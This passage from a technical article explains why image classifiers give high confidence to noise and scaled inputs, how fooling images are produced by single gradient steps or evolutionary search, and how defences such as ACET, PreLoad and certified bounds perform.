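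A theorem takes the linear explanation to its limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered what happens when every pixel value of an input $x$ is multiplied by the same number $\alpha$. For almost any $x$, there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

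The theorem covers networks with ReLUs and the usual fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers. Its one condition is that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any of the regions described below, which a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. The proof goes as follows:

1. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, every logit is therefore a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it.
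2. As $\alpha$ grows, the input $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight ray. The ray can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so it passes through finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ gains on every other class at a constant rate, and its lead grows without limit.
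4. The softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that tends to 1.

The words "almost any" exclude inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope in step 3.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent high confidence in the wrong label. It divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. The gap between the leading logit and the others then grows at $1/T$ of the previous rate as the input moves farther out, but it still has no limit, so the model reaches the same confidence at roughly $T$ times the distance. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs have high confidence.

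Hein and colleagues also found the smallest scaling factor $\alpha$ that gave real networks 99.9% confidence on each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images because many of their pixels are brighter than white. When the researchers clipped those pixels to white, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence in every dataset.

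This theorem concerns inputs moved arbitrarily far, but a perturbation budget allows only a very short move. Scaling a CIFAR-10-sized noise image by 8.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 227, while an FGSM step of 8/255 moves an image at most about 1.7. The theorem doesn't give the confidence at any particular distance or imply that the label changes along the way, so it can't explain the gibbon label. Both cases do involve logits that change linearly over some distance and a softmax that exaggerates the differences between them. Whether a short step produces a large lead for one logit depends on how steeply the logits change near the photograph, which has to be measured.

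Many current networks also fall outside the theorem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded however far the input is from the training data. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, normally use it. Batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded only on the training images. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a lead of 14 over every other logit is enough for 99.9% confidence even among 1,000 classes.

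### Newer networks, and mistakes with low confidence

The 2014 figures give the average confidence on mistakes across a whole test set after one gradient step. Few such figures have been published for current architectures. Recent papers more often report accuracy alone, or confidence under iterative attacks. The single-step evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of individual images, and in some of them the wrong label has only moderate or low confidence.

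In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and attacked it with FGSM. At a budget of 0.15, the network's prediction for one image of a 7 changed from "7" with 99.86% confidence to "1" with 70.69% confidence. The network still labelled 60.20% of the test digits correctly at this budget, but only 1.72% at 0.30. Many digits evidently change label between the two budgets, so it isn't surprising to find one that has only just changed at 0.15.

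A different measure of uncertainty also detected some mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) describes a classifier of landmines and unexploded ordnance that runs on each image several times, with random units switched off, and measures how much its answers vary. When PGD made it mislabel an image, this uncertainty rose to 2.454 at a perturbation budget of 0.02 and 5.614 at 0.03. FGSM had a similar but weaker effect. These figures come from a few displayed examples, and variation between runs is not the same as low softmax confidence.

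One reason some errors have low confidence is that FGSM raises the loss, which depends only on the probability of the right label. *SDM* (2026) shows that an attack can lower this probability without raising the probability of any wrong label above it. Suppose the right label in a ten-class problem falls to 15% and the other nine labels have about 9.4% each. The loss is 1.90, but the model still picks the right label. If the right label has 45% and a single wrong label has 55%, the model picks the wrong label, but the loss is only 0.80. A slightly stronger attack in the first case could produce an error with very low confidence.

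An iterative attack is less likely to leave the probability spread out like this. The gradient weights each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. When an attacker recomputes the gradient, a wrong class that has become more probable than the others gets more weight, and the next step tends to increase its lead. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so its weights come from the probabilities at the original photograph.

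The single-step attack, FGSM, also fails more often on current networks. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, correctly labelled 80.00% of unaltered images, 46.78% after FGSM and 5.12% after PGD. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 80.10%, 52.46% and 9.67%. The paper's distortion figures indicate that FGSM changed the images far more than PGD did, so larger changes didn't make up for using only one gradient. These accuracy figures don't measure confidence, but they show that error rates from 2014 are a poor guide to how one step affects a modern network.

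The evidence for confident mistakes is much stronger under iterative attacks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same designs, measuring overconfidence as average confidence on mistakes. Under PGD, the ordinary networks had higher confidence when wrong than when right, probably because the attack had pushed the few images they still classified correctly close to the boundary. The adversarially trained networks had lower confidence on their mistakes, but also on their correct answers.

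CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, also makes confident mistakes. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that on most of 16 datasets, 100-step attacks with a budget of only 1/255 made its probabilities more concentrated and its answers less accurate.

High confidence on an attacked image can be fragile. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a small mask across CIFAR-10 images and recorded the classifier's confidence at each position. Unaltered images mostly kept their labels and confidence. On images altered by nine attacks, including FGSM, confidence varied much more and often dropped sharply. The researchers attribute this to attacked images lying close to decision boundaries. An image can be close to a boundary and still get high confidence, because a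 small change in pixels can produce a large lead in the logits. In the linear example, a mistake with 99% confidence is 7.6/255 per pixel beyond the point where the label changed.

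## Starting from pure noise instead of a photograph

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an image that wasn't made from a photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) came out in December 2014, the same month Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM. It describes images that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that a network labels as a digit or an object with up to 99.99% confidence.

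Most of these fooling images were made by trial and error, without computing gradients. A program stored the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly took one of the stored images, altered it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the classifier gave the altered image higher confidence for any class than it had given that class's stored image, the altered image replaced the stored one.

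In one version of the search, every pixel started at a random value and changed independently of the others, so the images looked like static. In another, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

On MNIST, the search took fewer than 50 rounds of alteration and selection, called generations, to find static-like images that a small convolutional network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. It found such images for all ten digits, and they looked nothing like digits. Static-like images worked less well on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, their median confidence on AlexNet was only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes did have an image above 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's median of 86.7% on photographs it labelled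 correctly.

The patterned images often contain a feature of the class. The image AlexNet labels "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one it labels "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A person can often see the connection once they know the label, but wouldn't guess the label from the image.

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a classifier only has to learn to separate the training classes from each other. It therefore divides up the whole space of possible inputs, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real images of the class occupy. It classifies an image deep inside that region with high confidence even if the image resembles no real image of the class.

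### Noise with no gradient at all

Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that so much searching was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They gave their classifiers unaltered noise images, whose pixel values had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Noise images | Errors | Mean confidence on errors |
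|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST size | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten separate sigmoids | MNIST size | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST size | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis-function network | MNIST size | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 size | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The two-class linear model with 3,072 weights of +0.05 or −0.05 helps explain these figures. On this kind of noise, its score has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77. If the model's constant is zero, 43% of noise images score beyond ±2.2, which means at least 90% confidence. Most of the pixels' effects still cancel out, but the pixel values are so large that the remainder is often enough for high confidence. By contrast, random changes of 8/255 per pixel moved the same model's score by only about 0.09, so a random start alone has little effect on the score.

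The labels were very uneven. On MNIST, the maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled as frogs, and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks.

This bias varies between networks. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million noise images to a different MNIST classifier, which labelled most of them 8, the one digit that the maxout network had never chosen. They then averaged the noise images given each label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easily readable as those digits, so the labels weren't arbitrary. Noise that happened to be slightly brighter where a 3 has ink was presumably more likely to be labelled 3. The averages for CIFAR-10 did not resemble their classes.

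The imbalance can be extreme with 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin also tried a million random images on several ImageNet networks. ResNet-152 never used 564 of the labels, and SqueezeNet gave all million images the same label. These counts may not hold for ordinary static at full size, because the images were random mixtures of simple wave patterns and only 32 pixels across, while the networks had trained on 224-pixel images. The results still suggest that an attacker who wants a particular label could wait a very long time for noise to produce it.

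### Choosing the label with one step

An attacker therefore doesn't need the gradient to get a confident label from these networks. The gradient is useful for choosing which label it will be. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is short:

1. Choose a class $i$ and draw a noise image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's probability $p_i$ with respect to $x$.
3. Add $\epsilon$ times that gradient to $x$.
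4. Run the classifier on the result. If it fails to give class $i$, discard it and start again with new noise.

On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step succeeded on every draw for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%, and the average over the ten classes was 75.3%. Trucks show the effect of the gradient best, since the model never classified the noise as a truck before the step and always did afterward.

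Even a success rate of 24.7% is enough to be practical, because the attacker can keep drawing. The expected number of draws for an airplane is $1/0.247$, or about four, and the probability of at least one success in ten draws is

$$1 - (1 - 0.247)^{10} \approx 0.94$$

At the published rates, collecting one image for every class takes a total of 15 to 20 draws on average. Each draw requires computing one gradient and running the classifier one further time.

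The appendix is inconsistent about the step itself. The formula in the text adds the raw gradient, but the caption to a picture of "airplane" images describes a sign step. For noise images the choice can matter a great deal. The gradient of a softmax probability is

$$\nabla_x p_i = p_i \Big( \nabla_x z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j \Big)$$

The factor $p_i$ makes the raw gradient step tiny when the chosen class starts with almost no probability. A sign step avoids this, as it did for photographs.

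The appendix also refers to the sign method twice in its main text, and a sign step would more easily explain how attempts to produce a truck could succeed on every draw. The published success rates therefore probably come from sign steps. Goodfellow and colleagues don't give a value for $\epsilon$ either, so we can't tell how large a step was needed to reach those rates.

In the linear model, a small step would be enough. A sign step of 0.1 per pixel, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, moves the score by 15.4. That is 5.5 times the standard deviation of the scores that noise alone produces, so almost every draw would end up in the chosen class. A small step is less reliable in a deep network with ten classes, because the network's slopes change along the way and a step towards one class may also raise the score of another.

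### Impossible pixels and extra classes

The noise in these experiments was not a valid image. MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 puts only 34% of its values in that range, with half below 0 and 16% above 1. For CIFAR-10, the noise was about twice as spread out as the preprocessed training images.

This probably made high confidence easier to reach. Goodfellow and colleagues expected confidence to grow with distance from the training data, and the theorem on ReLU networks later confirmed this in the limit. Hein and colleagues typically had to scale up valid CIFAR-10 noise about eightfold before their network was almost certain of a label. The error rates of 98.35% and 93.4% may therefore overstate how often valid noise images would fool the same classifiers.

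The one-step method may also work less well with more classes. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because a step meant to raise one class can raise another by more. Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar in their evolved images, where AlexNet's confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, which have many classes in ImageNet. They suggested that this was partly because an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel also scores high for other spaniels, so the softmax splits the probability between them. They also suggested that AlexNet had learned dogs and cats better because it was trained on more images of them.

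With 1,000 classes, the chosen class may also need a larger logit lead to reach the same confidence. But a 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, and in a linear model with weights of similar size, this makes the effect of a sign step seven times as large relative to the effect of the noise. It isn't clear which of these differences would matter more on ImageNet. Nobody appears to have tested the one-step method on ImageNet or on a current network in published work, so the success rates from 2014 remain the main direct evidence.

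### Later attacks with many steps

Later work shows that fooling images exist for larger and newer networks, but it used long searches or many gradient steps to find them. Nguyen and colleagues had already used repeated gradient steps on AlexNet in 2014. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and continued until the network gave the chosen class 99.99% confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

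*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, using both the original amount of search effort and a larger amount. A query is one run of the classifier. The figures are median confidences over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Static-like images, 8,000 queries per class | Static-like images, 50,000 queries | Patterned images, 50,000 queries |
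|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 99.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 92.41% |

AlexNet thus seemed resistant to static in 2014 largely because the search stopped too soon. These results also support a claim in the appendix by Goodfellow and colleagues that the geometric patterns in the evolved images came from the search method and weren't needed to fool a network. ViT-B/16 was much easier to fool with static than either convolutional network.

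Gupta and colleagues also introduced a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps any change that raises the target's confidence. ViT-B/16 reached a median confidence of 99.61% with under 4% of the pixels altered. The search worked best when started from black and worst when started from random noise. All of these searches use only the classifier's outputs, so they are weak evidence of how far a single gradient step would get.

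The closest evidence comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from noise images drawn uniformly from the valid pixel range and took repeated gradient steps, clipping pixels to that range after each one, until the chosen class had more than 90% probability. On CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, the final images still looked like noise and had barely changed. For the networks with the largest high-confidence regions, the squared Euclidean distance between the starting and final images was close to zero, compared with about 512 between two unrelated noise images. A typical noise image therefore has valid images very close to it that these networks classify as any chosen class with high confidence. It is plausible that one well-chosen step would often be enough, but the researchers didn't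 measure how often.

They describe the same result in terms of dimension. The noise-like images that an ordinary network confidently calls cats vary in roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while photographs of cats vary in about ten. Part of this difference follows from the method, since noise varies in every direction and keeps that variation when it is changed only slightly, so the more informative finding is how little the noise changed before the network called it a cat.

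Salvatore and colleagues also attacked CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". The researchers started from noise and produced images that still looked like noise but scored 0.6 against descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and against a string of meaningless letters.

### When the noise becomes a picture

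A high-confidence result can be correct. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) argued that a robust classifier could respond acceptably to this attack by keeping its confidence low, or by becoming more confident only as the noise came to resemble the chosen class. If an attacker starts with noise, raises the probability of "dog" to 95% and ends up with a picture of a dog, the classifier is right.

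This can happen with adversarially trained networks. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated recognisable and varied pictures of ImageNet classes by raising the class's probability, using no other network. They took 60 gradient steps for each picture, so this is not a result about single steps. They drew each starting image from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the class, so unlike pure noise, it already had some of the class's usual colours and layout.

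The ImageNet pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This common measure is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. But the pictures' Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and should be low, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers, so the Inception Score probably overstates the pictures' quality.

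Their explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns too faint for a person to see, so a change that raises a class's probability has to add visible features of that class. Ordinary training does not require this. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites an earlier finding that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

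However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee recognisable pictures. Galloway and colleagues took 100 gradient steps from faint noise on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. The resulting images reached 100% confidence for every class, but most were unrecognisable. A few digits were almost readable, and the CIFAR-10 "ships" had extra blue near the corners. The different starting images may account for some of the contrast with the 2019 pictures, and so may the training, which used a maximum-norm budget for the Mądry networks and a Euclidean one for the image-generating networks.

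Salvatore and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by starting from the same kind of uniform noise on CIFAR-10 networks of increasing robustness. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable. At 60.04%, the dog and the horse were recognisable, and at 71.07% the deer was too. The other classes looked like noise even on the most robust of these networks. On ImageNet, highly robust networks produced textures and parts of objects.

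These pictures also lie much farther from the starting noise. The squared distance rose to about 600 for the classes with the smallest regions of high confidence. To cover that distance in one sign step, an attacker would have to change every pixel by about 0.44, nearly half of the range from black to white. There may be a shorter route than the one the researchers found, but a single small step from noise seems unlikely to produce either a confident mistake or a picture in these cases.

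A network can acquire some of this behaviour without adversarial training. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, trained two networks to read house numbers, one of them with a penalty on large weights. They then altered noise step by step until each network was fully confident. Digits were clearly visible in the images made with the penalised network, but the images made with the other network remained mostly noise.

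Researchers now use robust gradients to generate images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that adversarially trained CLIP models can also generate images, including ones that match a given text. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applied the idea to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. A robust classifier's gradient steers this process towards the chosen class, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* builds on the same approach. In these systems the classifier only guides the process, while a separate network trained to generate images produces most of the image.

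## Classifiers trained to be unsure about noise

An obvious remedy for a classifier that is confident about noise is to add noise images to its training data and penalise confidence on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014. They trained a maxout network until it gave no class a probability above 50% on Gaussian noise images, and its accuracy on real images didn't suffer. But changing a noise image by one gradient sign step could still fool it. They don't report a success rate or a step size, so we don't know how badly the remedy failed.

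The linear model with 3,072 inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose training shrinks its weights until its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 on noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel. Very probably, none of 100,000 noise images would get more than 63% confidence. But a sign step changes every pixel in the direction that moves the score the same way. A step of 0.5 per pixel moves the score by 2.77, which gives a typical noise image about 94% confidence. Random draws almost never line up like this, so we learn very little about the effect of a step from 100,000 successes on random noise.

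Unlike a linear model, a deep network can learn nearly constant outputs around each noise image. Training on the noise images alone doesn't require this, because the loss depends only on the confidence at the images themselves.

### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images. They filled it with patterned images from their evolutionary search, retrained the network and ran the search again on the new version. On MNIST they repeated this, adding 6,000 fooling images to the training set in the first round and 1,000 in each later round.

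The extra class did not protect the MNIST networks. The search reached a median confidence of 99.99% on the original network and 97.42% on the second. The median fell to 72.52% on the fourth network but rose to 97.55% on the fifth. It was 99.15% on the fifteenth, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class contained 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and without this imbalance retraining didn't prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can more easily tell the patterned images from photographs than from handwritten digits.

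The ImageNet network had at least partly learned to recognise the image generator's style. When given 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of generator, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Recognising the style helps against that generator, but the retest used the same search method and took no gradient steps, so it is weak evidence about other fooling images. A longer search might also have raised the 11.7%, as it later did for static-like images on an AlexNet without a fooling class.

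### Low confidence at the worst nearby point

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that need no extra class. Both keep the usual cross-entropy loss on real images and add a penalty for confidence on noise. Write $c(z)$ for the classifier's confidence on a noise image $z$. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log c(z)\big]$$

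The second term is smallest when all $K$ classes have probability $1/K$. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) penalises the highest confidence anywhere within the budget around each noise image:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \log c(u)\Big]$$

Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so ACET approximates it with PGD. For every batch, ACET takes 40 gradient steps to turn the noise images into adversarial noise, then trains the network to be unsure about it. This is adversarial training on noise instead of photographs, with equal class probabilities as the target.

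Hein and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so half of each batch was noise. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing pixels uniformly at random. They then blurred all of them and stretched the contrast back to the full range, which turned the fine static into soft blotches.

The networks were tested on new noise of the same kind, attacked with 200 PGD steps and a budget of 0.3. The table gives each network's average confidence. The plain network was trained in the usual way.

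| Training data | Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| SVHN | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |

The CEDA network for CIFAR-10 had the lowest possible confidence on random noise but had almost full confidence in one class after the attack. The ACET network had low confidence in both tests, and its error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the plain network.

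The comparison with Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment is loose, because they took one step and this attack took 200. CEDA's 0.985 shows that the network is confident at some points near the noise images, but a single step might not reach them. CEDA may have flattened the network at the noise image, where a single-step attack computes its only gradient, while an iterative attack can find a useful slope further out. ACET's 0.112 is better evidence of resistance than low confidence after one step would be, since 200 steps usually search the neighbourhood more thoroughly. However, this attack may have missed points with higher confidence, and it used a kind of noise seen in training and the same perturbation limit.

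MNIST is an exception, since CEDA resisted the attack there without adversarial noise in training. A later CEDA network for MNIST, trained with photographs as its meaningless inputs, also resisted a stronger set of attacks that started from uniform noise, so the weakness of the first attack probably doesn't fully explain the result.

ACET had a smaller effect on attacked photographs, which it had never trained on. Under an 80-step attack with a budget of 0.1, its average confidence on CIFAR-10 was 0.633, compared with 1.000 for the plain network. But a confidence threshold separated the attacked photographs from the originals barely better than chance.

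*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) trains a classifier on altered photographs, with a target that depends on the size of the alteration. For a tiny change, the target is the correct label. As the change grows, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes, which it reaches at the largest change allowed in training. The trained classifier rejects inputs on which its confidence is low. The hope is that confidence will also stay low for even larger changes, so that the classifier rejects those too.

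### Guarantees far from the data

ReLU networks trained with ACET still reach high confidence when their inputs are scaled up far enough. ACET mostly increases how much scaling this takes. On CIFAR-10, it raised the median scaling factor at which noise reached 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, 3.4% still received more than 95% confidence with ACET, compared with 99.9% for the plain network. On SVHN, the ACET figure was still 50.2%.

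Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs whose logit grows faster than any other. Let $G(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes just before its logits. An ordinary class has a logit that is linear in these features, while the extra class uses their squares:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot G(x) + b_k, \qquad z_{K+1} = w_{K+1} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}$$

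All the weights in $w_{K+1}$ are positive and multiply squared features, so large features of either sign raise the extra logit. As an input moves away from the data, the features of a ReLU network almost always grow without limit. The squared term in the extra logit eventually exceeds the linear terms in the other logits, and the network predicts the extra class.

They tested this with uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. They set the threshold so that the network accepted 95% of real test images, then counted how many noise inputs it accepted. PreLoad accepted none on any of five datasets, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted all of them. A network with an extra class that used a normal linear logit accepted 20% on average over five runs on CIFAR-10. The reported error margin matches one run accepting all the noise and the other four accepting none.

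Squaring the features made little difference on more realistic unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, PreLoad accepted an average of 6.0% of them, and the linear extra class accepted 5.7%. PreLoad might resist a small step from a valid noise image, but its theorem gives no bound for one. The theorem covers only the limit as inputs are scaled up, and noise multiplied by 10,000 is far outside the range of valid pixels.

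### Certified bounds near an image

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the confidence that any change within the budget can produce. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks to have low limits around out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the networks' classes.

They calculated the limits with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each pixel starts with the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. Suppose one unit computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$ and its smallest is $2(0.4) - 3(0.3) = -0.1$. A ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 0.9, which goes on to the next layer. At the end, the method gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$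 on each logit difference $z_k - z_l$, and therefore a limit on confidence:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} c(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

The limit can be much higher than the true maximum, because the calculation ignores that different units depend on the same pixels and may not be able to reach their extremes at the same time. Training therefore has to lower the limit itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks this way on a large collection of small photographs, and the guarantees carried over to noise and other images that the networks had not trained on.

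The table shows average confidences on unaltered images and average certified limits for the networks they recommend.

| Network | Budget | Images | Confidence | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Uniform noise | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | Uniform noise | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Uniform noise | 12.0% | 12.3% |
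| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 23.1% | 64.4% |

For uniform noise, these limits rule out the failure that Goodfellow and colleagues found, at least within the stated budgets. This holds no matter how many steps an attack takes. The limits are much weaker for images that resemble the training classes and almost worthless for handwritten letters. Some letters look like digits, so high confidence on a letter isn't always a mistake.

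The CIFAR-10 network was as accurate as a plain network of the same design, at 90.1%, but it was less confident in general, even on the images it was meant to recognise. Its average confidence on real CIFAR-10 test images was 64.1%, compared with 95.1% for the plain network.

Certificates are especially useful here because training for low confidence can make the attack fail. If every ReLU in a layer receives a negative input, the layer outputs zero and the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero. A sign step then leaves the image unchanged, even if a confident point lies nearby. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that random starts could make this worse on MNIST, because noise of up to 0.3 per pixel often moved the image into such a flat region. They had more success with random starts of at most 0.01 per pixel, higher-contrast starting images, and images that had already fooled other networks.

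### Stronger attacks on later defences

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked newer versions of ACET and a related method, ATOM, which focuses training on difficult out-of-distribution images. These networks had trained on photographs instead of noise, and their developers had reported near-perfect results against attacks with a budget of 8/255.

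Meinke and colleagues altered each out-of-distribution image to raise the network's confidence, using several gradient attacks with different starting points and one gradient-free attack. They then measured the AUC, the probability that a random test image from the network's own dataset gets higher confidence than a random altered image. Guessing would score 50%. With an attack budget of only 0.01, less than a third of 8/255, the ACET network for CIFAR-100 scored 0.3% on blurred noise. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 scored 98.3% in the same test, so the training method doesn't reliably produce a robust network.

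The result also depends on the choice of noise. Meinke and colleagues retrained the defences for CIFAR-10 and ran attacks starting from both uniform static and blurred noise, again with a budget of 0.01. Outlier exposure, in the second row, trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on unrelated photographs, but doesn't attack those photographs during training.

| CIFAR-10 network | AUC under attack, static | AUC under attack, blurred noise |
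|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.1% | 0.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| ACET | 99.9% | 40.2% |
| ATOM | 100.0% | 73.2% |

Testing only on static would make outlier exposure look almost perfectly robust. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that SVHN networks also struggled with blurred noise, and suggested that this was because house numbers are similarly smooth. The high scores on static may also overstate its robustness, since Meinke and colleagues could not rule out that a stronger attack would lower them. Because the AUC only compares confidences, attacked noise classified with 95% confidence still counts as a success for the defence if the real image gets 99%.

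Their own method, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a small separate network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image belongs to the classifier's domain. If $s_k(x)$ is the classifier's usual probability for class $k$, the combined probability is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, s_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

The combined confidence can't exceed $\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}q(x)$, however confident the classifier is. With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on $q$, the maximum is 28%. Only the small network needs a certificate, so the classifier can have any design. A constraint on the small network's final weights also makes $q$ fall to zero far from the data in almost every direction. This prevents the combined confidence from approaching 100% there, as it can in ordinary ReLU networks.

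ProoD had 94.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for the plain network, but its guarantees were modest. The guaranteed AUC was 53.3% for photographs of house numbers and 38.2% for blurred noise. The results look worse at a fixed confidence threshold, which a user has to choose in practice. With a threshold that accepted 95% of real CIFAR-10 images, the attacks got at least 98.7% of the out-of-distribution images accepted in each of the four main tests. Meinke and colleagues concluded that no method at the time could give a useful guarantee at such a threshold.

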